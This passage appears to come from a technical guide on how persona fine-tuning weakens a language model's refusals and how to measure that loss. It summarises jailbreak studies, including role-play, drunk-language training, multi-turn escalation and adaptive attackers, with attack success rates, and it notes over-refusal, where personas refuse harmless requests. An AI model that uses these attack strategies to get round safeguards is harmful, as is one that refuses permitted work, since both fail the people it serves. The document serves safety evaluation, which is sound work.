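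The reported results lack an important control, a model trained on normal answers to the same questions and tested on the framed requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers can also weaken refusals, as the Alpaca and Dolly results showed. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning on thousands of examples without refusals, regardless of the character.

### Forecasting how far a persona spreads

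A developer who trains a persona on one subject also needs to know whether the persona will appear on other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* examined this in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some versions were trained to give unsafe advice on medical or extreme-sports questions, and others to flatter the user on legal or medical questions.

Both personas spread to new subjects. Sycophancy appeared about as often on new subjects as on the one used in training. Unsafe advice usually increased more slowly on new subjects, and how much it spread depended on both the training subject and the test subject. This agrees with *Character as a Latent Variable*, where the sycophantic trait also carried over to other domains more strongly than the evil one.

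The relationship between subjects was regular enough to allow forecasts. If p₁ is the share of answers that show the persona on the trained subject and p₂ is the share on a new subject, then

Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Each pair of subjects has its own constants α and β. In an invented example with α = −1 and β = 0.5, if a model gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions, the formula gives −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for cooking, or about 31%. If the medical rate were 50%, the forecast would be about 16%.

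To test the forecasts, the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast. The median was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, so the forecasts for unsafe advice are less reliable. OLMo-3-7B was a clear outlier in one pair of subjects, with a β of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

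Before a developer can make this forecast, someone has to train several models on similar data and measure the persona on both subjects. So the method is most useful to a team that applies the same recipe to one model after another.

Changing the learning rate or the strength of regularisation mostly weakened the persona on both subjects together. Training only the last three layers of a model made unsafe advice spread less for the same strength on the trained subject, but it did not contain sycophancy. These results concern how often a persona appears in answers to ordinary questions, and the study did not measure refusal of harmful requests.

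### Models trained to write like drunk people

The way a character writes might also matter. Markovic (2026), in *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reported in September that models taught to write like drunk people had become easier to jailbreak. The report is based on *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, in which Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) trained models on 57,219 messages from a Reddit forum about drinking and the website Texts From Last Night. People wrote these messages, and GPT-4o only supplied prompts that could have led to them, so the study is evidence about persona data but not about synthetic text.

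Shetty and colleagues sent each model 100 harmful requests in single messages. They also tested models that had no extra training but received a prompt telling them to act drunk. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) per request.

| Model | Told to act drunk | Fine-tuned on drunk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% |

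Telling Llama 3.1 and Mistral to act drunk did more damage than training them on drunk messages. It's harder to say how much damage the training did, because the tables don't show how the original models handled the same requests without the drunk prompt.

A toxicity filter would not have made this dataset safe. Shetty and colleagues removed the toxic messages, about a fifth of the total, and trained the three smaller models again. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 58% for Llama 2 and 81% for Mistral, and fell only to 60% for Llama 3.1.

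Shetty and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary dialogues with typing errors added. The attack success rate (ASR) was 40% for Llama 2, 50% for Llama 3.1 and 85% for Mistral. They conclude that typing errors alone do not explain the harm, but these results support that only weakly. The ASR from the misspelt dialogues was nearly four-fifths of that from the drunk messages in the two Llama models, and more in Mistral. Much of the effect may come from fine-tuning on any untidy chat.

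OpenAI's checks blocked fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the drunk messages but allowed fine-tuning GPT-4 on them.

### Behaviour tied to the chat format

Developers usually teach a character through chat, and the character may fade when the model does other work. A small test in 2026 used public versions of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each version had learned one of ten characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, from machine-written chat data. A classifier that predicted the character from the model's writing scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat answers, where 1 is perfect.

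The same models then worked as agents, calling a series of software tools and finally sending an email. The classifier's score on those emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. In a follow-up, the models drafted the email without any tools, and the character was more evident. Most of the loss therefore seemed to come from the agent setting, and a smaller part from writing an email instead of a chat answer.

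Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained to recognise the characters only from chat answers. Still, the test suggests that synthetic chat data can teach a behaviour that partly depends on the chat format. The test measured traits, not refusals, so we do not know whether refusals learned in chat would also weaken outside it. A developer whose character will also use tools should test its refusals during tool use.

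### Choices for the data builder

The choice of characters is the check with the most evidence behind it. In the role-play experiments, models refused much less when playing villains than when playing benign characters, and sycophantic training made models easier to attack. Builders who don't need villainous or sycophantic characters should leave them out.

A builder who needs a villain can at least look for the riskiest examples. Zhao and colleagues do this by giving the original model two different system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. They flag a training question x with answer y if

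π_unsafe(y | x) > π_role(y | x),

which means that the answer is more likely under the prompt with the added instructions. (Their version divides both sides by the answer's probability without a system prompt, which does not change the result.) This flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's.

They kept the flagged examples in the training data but added a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour on them. The table shows average refusal rates for Llama-3-8B, including a comparison in which they applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples.

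| Training on role-play data | Direct requests | Five jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.97% | 46.10% |
| Penalty on random examples | 82.86% | 46.42% |
| Penalty on flagged examples | 87.08% | 62.48% |

Most of the benefit on direct requests came from the penalty itself, but under jailbreaks only penalizing the flagged examples made a real difference. A builder who tested only direct requests would therefore have underrated the screening. The penalty on flagged examples did not reduce the model's role-play score. Zhao and colleagues did not test deleting the flagged examples instead.

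The evidence on whether characters should sometimes decline in role is indirect. When Zhao and colleagues added a few general safety examples to the role-play data, refusal of direct AdvBench requests rose by about 8 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Qwen, but refusal under AIM fell by about 2 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen. In Gemma, both fell. These results fit the idea that refusals learned outside a role do not carry over into it, although the drops under AIM are small. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, however, resistance to jailbreaks depended little on whether the fine-tuning answers matched the model's persona.

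None of the role-play experiments compared training data with and without refusals in the character's own voice. Zhao and colleagues give an example of such a refusal, in which a model playing Hawking declined a question about making bullets because, as a physicist, he knew nothing about firearms. A builder could write similar refusals for Albert and train one model with them and one without. Including these refusals would be a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unproven.

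The builder also has to decide what share of the dialogues should be multi-turn, but any figure would be a guess, because none of these experiments varied the number of turns. The role-play, trait and drunk-language datasets all pair a single question or instruction with a single answer. If users will talk to Albert for an hour at a time, it seems reasonable to include some long dialogues in which a harmful request comes late and Albert declines it.

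## Comparing refusal before and after training

A developer has to test the model to find out whether training weakened its refusals, because checks on the data can only show that it might. The developer needs to measure all four cells of the comparison and do some of this work before training starts.

### Preparing the comparison

Before training, the developer should save an exact copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, and leave it unchanged. Published refusal rates for the same model can't replace this copy, because they come from tests with different requests, different settings and probably a different judge.

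The developer also needs a control, which is a second model trained in the same way on different answers. Without one, a drop in refusals might come from any further training rather than from the synthetic text. Schaffelder and Gatt used models they trained on human answers to the same prompts as a control. Suppose refusal in role-play fell by 40 points after training on synthetic answers and by 10 points after training on human ones. The extra 30-point drop would then come from some difference between the two sets of answers.

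The difference between the models trained on synthetic answers and those trained on human answers could come from the length of the answers rather than who wrote them. The synthetic answers in that study were about three times as long, so the models trained on them also processed more text. A developer can reduce this problem by asking the source model for answers about as long as the human ones.

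Human-written control data is harder to get for personas, because few people will write thousands of dialogues as a character such as Albert the butler. An easier control is to have the source model answer the same questions in its normal voice. The experiments on trained traits lacked this control. It would show how much the character adds to the weakening of refusals, but not how synthetic text compares with human text.

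A third possible control is to train the model on its own answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that Llama-3.2-1B became only slightly more harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers to Dolly's questions, and was much less harmful than after training on the human answers. The paper concludes that the content of the answers caused most of the increase in harmfulness, not the mechanics of fine-tuning. But this control is not neutral either, because the 8B model that Schaffelder and Gatt trained on its own answers became much easier to jailbreak.

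### Settings that must stay the same

The two cells in each column of the four-cell table should differ only in training. If the developer tests the trained model with a new system prompt, or with different markers around the assistant's turn, either could cause a change in refusals.

The same applies to *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety*, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the setting made no clear difference to the Mistral models. The researchers recommend testing at every setting users can choose. A developer who can test only one should use the one most users will get.

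Comparison is also harder when a model is accessed through a company's own service, which may add safeguards. When the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became less harmful, whereas the open models had become more harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models on biological research prompts in May 2026, found a similar problem with refusals. Almost all of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same policy code, so the paper attributes them more to how the models were accessed than to their weights. A developer who tests the original model through a filtered service and the trained one on a local machine may therefore be measuring the loss of the filter rather than the effect of training.

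Chance also affects training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. One training run can show that a particular checkpoint refuses less, but a developer needs several to attribute the change to the dataset.

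The result also depends on which checkpoint the developer tests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, but in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* it kept rising or stayed high. Because the pattern is unpredictable, Vishnubhotla and colleagues choose the checkpoint by how well it does the task it was trained for, which is sensible because a developer would probably release that version. Choosing the checkpoint with the best refusal rate and then reporting that rate would make the training look safer than it was.

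### Direct requests for the baseline

The developer needs a set of direct requests for the single-turn baseline and reuses them inside the role-play. None of these requests should appear in the training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, keeps its test items private for this reason.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and found that whether a model appeared more or less harmful after training could depend on the collection. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a selection from BeaverTails. A developer should therefore choose the requests before seeing any results and report each collection separately.

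The developer also has to decide what to score. A *refusal score* records whether the model declined the request, while a *harmfulness score* records whether the response contains something dangerous. In the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some answers from models trained on Alpaca were neither refusals nor harmful, so the models' compliance rates were higher than their rates of harmful answers. In the smallest model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety*, a fine-tuned Llama model was asked for political insults and replied with a mild remark about the economy. The judge counted the request as fulfilled, although the reply scored only 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity.

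The refusal rate better measures whether training changed the model's willingness to decline, and the harmfulness score shows how much the change matters. If the four-cell table has room for only one measure, a developer should use the refusal rate in all four cells and report harmfulness beside the table.

### Harmless requests and the Safety Index

A model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so the baseline also needs harmless requests. The most useful ones resemble harmful requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, runs a similar test of over-refusal and gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each of its more than 1,010 harmful prompts with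 a harmless counterpart and scores each model separately for risk and over-refusal.

Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones can help explain a drop in refusals. If the trained model refuses fewer of both, it may have become more willing to comply with any request. If it refuses fewer harmful requests but as many harmless ones as before, it has become worse at telling the two apart. To tell which has happened in role-play, a developer also needs to test harmless requests made within the role-play.

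Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the benchmarking company's Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It uses four public evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and a fifth that the company built to test whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

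The test conditions are meant to reproduce what a motivated attacker would have. Artificial Analysis reaches proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, but it would be a mistake to mix the two conditions in a before-and-after comparison, for the reasons given above. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and omits subjects that require judgement, such as bias and manipulation, so a persona that became more willing to flatter or manipulate its users could keep a high score.

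A combined score can also hide a change in refusals. Suppose a score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests, counted twice, with the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90.7. If training lowers the refusal rate to 90% and raises the answer rate to 92%, the score is still 90.7, although the model now complies with two and a half times as many harmful requests. A developer can test both kinds of request, as the index does, but should compare the two rates separately.

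### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer tests the household assistant on 200 harmful requests before and after training it on Albert's dialogues, and puts the same requests into multi-turn role-play. For simplicity, each request gets one conversation and one result. The next section covers repeated attempts and scoring whole conversations.

| Refusal rate | Before | After | Change |
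|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 96% (192 of 200) | 94% (188 of 200) | −2 points |
| Multi-turn role-play | 80% (160 of 200) | 40% (80 of 200) | −40 points |

Refusal in role-play has halved, while refusal of direct requests has barely moved. The extra loss in role-play is the difference between the two changes:

(80 − 40) − (96 − 94) = 38 percentage points.

Subtracting the loss of refusals on direct requests matters because some of the loss in role-play might reflect a general weakening that affects both. Here that general weakening is at most small.

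A sample of 200 requests can give a misleading result by chance, so the developer should report a range too. If we treat the four cells as independent samples, the uncertainty of the extra loss comes from adding up the uncertainty of each cell:

√[ (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 200 ] ≈ 0.050.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, or roughly 28 to 48 points. To halve the width, the developer would need about four times as many requests. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for variation between training runs, which reached nine points in the Llama example above.

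Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose attack success rate differs by more than 15 points between test regimes. A similar rule for refusal rates would flag both the trained assistant, whose two rates are 54 points apart, and the original, whose rates were already 16 points apart. Comparing the gaps before and after training is necessary to see that 38 of the 54 points are new.

### Why a score near 100% can hide a loss

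Percentage points can be misleading near the top of the scale. A fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97% triples the number of harmful requests the model lets through. Many well-known sets of direct requests are now too easy to show much of a drop. Stanford AIMS Lab marks both *HarmBench*, for which it lists results from 81 models on 400 direct requests, and *XSTest* as saturated. Even under attack, the newest closed models rarely fail. According to Gray Swan, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons in November 2026 succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

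One remedy is to use *odds*, the number of refusals for each request that the model doesn't refuse. A refusal rate p has odds of p / (1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that number. In the invented example, the odds for direct requests fell from 24 to 15.7, a factor of about 1.5. The odds in role-play fell from 4 to 0.67, a factor of 6. In log-odds, the extra loss is

(log 4 − log 0.67) − (log 24 − log 15.7) ≈ 1.4,

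so the odds of refusal fell about 3.9 times as much in role-play as on direct requests. If training had cut the odds for direct requests by a factor of 6 as well, the direct refusal rate would have dropped to 80%, not 94%. The extra loss in role-play is therefore more than an effect of the scale.

A larger drop in percentage points on role-play tests doesn't necessarily mean that training weakened refusal more in role-play. Suppose direct refusal fell from 99% to 97% and role-play refusal from 60% to 33%. The role-play drop would be 25 points larger, but the odds of refusal would have fallen by about the same factor, 3.1, in both tests. The training might then have weakened refusal everywhere to the same degree, with the damage visible only where the original model had been less reliable. A developer who looked only at points might search for a special weakness in role-play that didn't exist.

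Log-odds are much less precise when failures are rare. For the original example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.4, so the odds may have fallen anywhere from 1.4 to 11 times as much in role-play. About four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the direct requests, because the model complied with only 8 of them before training and 12 afterwards. The odds have no finite value when the refusal rate is exactly 100%, so a common fix is to add 0.5 to each count before calculating.

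The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points describe how many more harmful requests will get through, which is what matters to the people using the model. Log-odds are better for testing whether training affects role-play differently from direct requests. A developer can also reduce the problem by adding direct requests that the original model refuses only some of the time, since a drop is easier to see on those.

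### Paired requests need a paired test

All four cells contain the same 200 requests, though the calculation above treated each cell as if it contained different ones. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and the developer can learn more by looking at what happened to each one. Here is one way the role-play results could have come about.

| Role-play | Refused after training | Not refused after training |
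|---|---|---|
| Refused before training | 75 | 85 |
| Not refused before training | 5 | 35 |

*McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 90 requests whose result changed, because the other 110 give no information about the direction of the change. If the training had no effect, a request would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and a split as uneven as 85 to 5 would be extremely unlikely. The drop from 96% to 94% on direct requests is not good evidence of any change. It could mean, for example, that the model stopped refusing 7 requests and started refusing 3, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

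Pairing usually narrows the interval as well. The 95% interval for the 40-point drop is about 9 points either way if the cells are independent, and about 7.5 with the paired counts in the table. For the extra loss, the developer can score each request as its change in role-play minus its change on the direct version, counting a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The average score is still 38 points, and the interval is now about 8 points either way if the changes on the two tests are unrelated.

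The *bootstrap* is a simpler method for a complicated test. The developer draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the extra loss. All four results for each request must stay together. After the developer repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the recalculated values gives the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this kind of resampling to compare models, drawing whole pairs to preserve the link within each pair.

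The developer should first read the conversations for the 85 requests in the paired table that the model refused in role-play before training but not after.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the example has assumed that every refusal rate is correct. In practice a judge model produces them, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It may fail to recognise a refusal, or count something else as one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as not refusals. If the true refusal rate is θ, the judge will report

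observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term is the refusals it catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

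Suppose the judge reports that Albert refused 40% of the role-play requests after training, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

(0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.75 ≈ 47%.

We assume the judge detects a fraction 0.80 of real refusals, so it misses one in five. It could easily miss that many if the model, playing Albert, declines by changing the subject to the silver instead of apologising and mentioning its guidelines. We have to assume a figure because evidence is lacking on how often judges miss refusals spoken in character.

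There is better evidence that a judge can mislabel unusual responses. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, some answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27.01% to 48.74% after this training, but some of that increase is probably due to mislabelling. The researchers recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses as well, since a high value suggests that the text may not make sense. This check wouldn't flag Albert's refusals, because they are coherent.

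A judge that misses in-character refusals exaggerates the drop only if it misses more of them after training than before. If its error rates are the same before and after training, it makes the drop look smaller, because the measured drop is the real one multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. Exaggeration is likely when training changes how the model refuses. For example, the original assistant may drop the role and refuse in stock phrases that the judge recognises, while the trained one refuses as Albert.

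To see how much this matters, suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.98 in the other three cells and its specificity is 0.95 in all four.

| Cell | Judge's rate | Sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before | 96% | 0.98 | 98% |
| Direct, after | 94% | 0.98 | 96% |
| Role-play, before | 80% | 0.98 | 81% |
| Role-play, after | 40% | 0.80 | 47% |

The drop in role-play is now 34 points instead of 40, and the extra loss is about 32 instead of 38. The conclusion still holds, but refusal in role-play has now fallen by slightly less than half. If the drop were smaller, the same errors could account for most of it.

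Using one set of error rates for every cell would give a very different answer. With a sensitivity of 0.80 throughout, the role-play rate before training becomes 100%, and the drop grows to 53 points. The direct rate before training becomes 121%, which is impossible and shows that the judge's error rates can't have been the same there. An error of ten points in the wrong direction would be harder to notice.

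Researchers disagree somewhat about when it is safe to reuse a judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting for these errors still works when the mix of good and bad responses changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler tested a case where the rates differed, with a Mistral judge marking biology answers by two models. The sum sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could then produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler's warning seems more relevant to persona training, because the purpose of that training is to change how the model speaks.

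The developer therefore needs people to label a random sample of responses from each cell, without telling them which cell or model a response came from. Checking only the responses that the judge labelled as refusals would show how many were false alarms, but not how many refusals it missed. The labellers also need a clear rule for mixed cases. If Albert protests at length and then gives the instructions anyway, the response isn't a refusal.

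*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from a different field of checking a model judge and correcting for its errors. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. They checked it on 164 pairs and found that it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, using a bootstrap that varied both the papers and the judge's error rates. They note that this method assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

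Correcting the bias makes the result less precise, because the error rates are also estimates. With 200 responses in the role-play cell after training, the uncorrected 40% has an interval of about 7 points either way. If the developer estimates the judge's error rates from 100 real refusals and 100 other responses, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the corrected 47% an interval of about 11 points either way. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that would be the real refusals, where the judge makes most of its mistakes.

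For a test as small as this example, the developer could skip the correction, because a few people could read all 800 responses in the four cells. A judge model starts to save work when the developer adds control models, repeated training runs and several checkpoints. Even then, people need to recheck the judge whenever the tested model's way of refusing changes.

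## Measuring refusal in multi-turn role-play

In the worked example, each harmful request led to one role-play conversation with one result. But a long conversation gives a model several chances to comply, so the developer also has to decide who writes the user's messages, when the conversation ends and what counts as a failure. Two tests that differ in these choices can give very different refusal rates for the same model.

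Multi-turn role-play tests have three main designs. In a *fixed dialogue*, someone writes all the user's messages before the test begins. An *adaptive tester*, either a person or another model, reads each reply before choosing the next message. In a *prepared persona dialogue*, the tester adds a single test request to the end of a harmless conversation with a character.

### Fixed dialogues

Fixed dialogues suit a before-and-after comparison because both versions of the model receive the same messages. But later messages may not fit the model's replies. If Albert declines to describe the linen cupboard and the script then has the child thank him for describing it, the rest of the conversation no longer puts much pressure on him, and the test may make the model look safer than it would be with a real user.

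*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same prompts. On average, 21.0% of the single-turn prompts and 24.1% of the multi-turn prompts succeeded, but the differences were much larger in individual models. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in the multi-turn version and 8.3% only in the single-turn version. For GPT-3.5, no attack worked only in the multi-turn version, while in 33.3% of cases only the single-turn version worked. Developers should therefore compare the two results for each request, as in the paired table earlier, and not just the averages.

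*MultiBreak* (2026) also compared multi-turn dialogues with single messages that an attack-writing model produced for the same harmful goals. The dialogues succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, the benchmark groups its dialogues by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed. The six-turn group therefore consists of goals for which a six-turn attack had already succeeded, which may explain part of the gap.

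In *SafeDialBench* (2025), which includes role-play among its forms of pressure, safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The paper attributes this to innocent messages that each move the conversation a little closer to unsafe subjects, until the model responds unsafely. A late drop could also occur because the most harmful messages come late in the script. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could keep the harmful request the same and vary how many messages come before it.

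### Adaptive testers

An adaptive tester behaves more like a determined user. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported that human testers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% against defences with single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. The comparison changed the tester as well as the number of turns, so it does not isolate the effect of multiple turns.

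Adaptive tests are harder to interpret because the results depend so much on the tester. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that they vary with how the tester uses earlier replies, when it retries or changes direction, how many turns it may take and who judges success. One attack method may have a higher ASR than another only because it searches for longer. To compare a model before and after training, the developer should use the same tester with the same limits and stopping rule. The two versions will still receive different messages because the tester responds to what each one writes, so it helps to average the results of several conversations for each request.

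To save money, a developer might record the conversations that got the trained model to comply and replay them to the original model. This would exaggerate the effect of training. The tester found those conversations by searching for weaknesses in the trained model, so some would probably fail on the original even if it were just as weak overall. Also replaying conversations that worked on the original to the trained model would at least reveal this bias.

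*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios for the security of AI agents. Its design separates what the attacking model learns from what the conversation does to the defending model. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies, but each message starts a new interaction for the defender. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% to 1% when only the attacker's first message counted. Any additional success in later rounds must come from the attacker's extra tries or from what it has learned, because the defender has no record of earlier rounds.

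### Requests after a prepared persona dialogue

Luz de Araujo and colleagues wanted to measure refusal at many points in a long role-play without generating a new conversation for every test question. They had seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families play eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also ran each model without a persona.

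In one type of dialogue, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user asked ordinary questions, taken from real conversations with language models, about topics such as recipes and travel plans. Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The models went through each dialogue twice, with the questions in a different order each time.

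The researchers then cut every dialogue at ten evenly spaced points. In a dialogue of t rounds with n cuts, cut number i comes after

kᵢ = ⌊ i × t / (n − 1) ⌋

rounds, where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. For 102 rounds and ten cuts, this gives 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. At each cut they added one of XSTest's 450 safe and unsafe prompts and recorded the reply. They then went back to the same cut for the next prompt, so no test question could influence another.

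In the notation introduced earlier, the refusal rate for persona p after conversation h is

R(p, h) = (1 / N) × Σ s( f(p, h, x) ),

where the sum runs over N harmful requests x, and s is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. By leaving h or p empty, a tester can separate the effects of the role and the conversation, which the right-hand column of the four-cell table combines.

At the start of the dialogues, the personas made the models refuse harmful requests less often and harmless ones more often. As the dialogues went on, the refusal rate for harmful requests moved back towards that of the models without a persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, first answered a question about causing pain but firmly refused the same question after 102 rounds.

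At the same time, the models' answers matched their personas less and less, especially when the user asked for practical help. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also looked for combinations of words that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one, and found 41% fewer of them at the end of the dialogues. They suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the short description of the character, so the model returns to its default behaviour. If so, the models mostly stopped playing their characters rather than learning to play them more safely.

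In the interview dialogues, the models also refused more harmless requests as the conversations went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused, saying that even a fictional massacre was unacceptable. Some of the rise in refusals of harmful requests may therefore reflect a greater tendency to refuse any request. Refusals of harmless requests did not rise in the dialogues about practical tasks, so developers should test with the kind of conversation their users will have.

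The way the researchers counted refusals may also have affected the result. They told the judge model to count only explicit statements of unwillingness or inability, not jokes, digressions or criticism of the question. When Gemma 3 4B, playing the office manager Michael Scott, was asked about shooting a politician, it answered as if the question were about exposing the politician's faults. The answer did not help with violence, but it did not count as a refusal under this rule. If characters often evade questions this way, their initial refusal rates understate how often they avoid giving harmful help, and some of the later improvement is only a change of style. A human rater agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 responses, but the rater followed the same rule. Reporting a harmfulness score alongside the refusal rate would help distinguish harmless evasions from harmful answers.

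These results suggest that longer role-play isn't always more dangerous. *SafeDialBench* attributes the late drop in safety to a build-up of innocent messages, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no such drop after 100 rounds of innocent conversation, probably because those conversations weren't leading towards anything harmful. The user's goal may therefore affect safety more than the number of messages does.

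A *trained* persona also may not become safer with time. The characters in this experiment existed only in the system prompt, so the models could return to their normal behaviour. Training on Albert's dialogues changes that normal behaviour. In the experiments that Lambert describes, models trained on a character maintained it better than models that were only prompted. Albert might therefore be as willing to comply after 100 rounds as at the beginning, but nobody in these studies tested that.

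A developer who uses this design before and after training has to choose whose replies go into the prepared dialogue. If each version of the model writes its own, the test is closer to real use, but the two versions see different conversations. If both receive the same saved dialogue, at least one has to continue text it did not write. The developer can run both tests. If the trained model refuses less only when it reads its own earlier replies, those replies contribute to the drop in refusals.

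### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

In May 2026, Cisco published the largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-turn prompts, or 2,006 per model. The multi-turn tests included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. Cisco reports the attack success rate (ASR) per prompt for the single-turn tests and per attack for the multi-turn tests. The single-turn rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Micro in the table are as reported by SC Media.

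| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.85% |

A ranking based on single-turn attacks would be a poor guide to the multi-turn results. Nova Micro was the most vulnerable model in the single-turn tests but was far less vulnerable than Gemini 3 Pro in the multi-turn tests. All three of Amazon's Nova models had a lower ASR in the multi-turn tests.

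Cisco also sorted the multi-turn attacks by strategy. Role-play and persona adoption had the highest ASR of the five types, at 29.89% across all the models, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. ASR varied much more between models than between strategies. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so a developer can't use the 29.89% to predict the ASR of a particular model. The figure also doesn't show how much of the risk came from the role and how much from the multi-turn format, since Cisco does not report results for the same role-play attacks sent as single messages.

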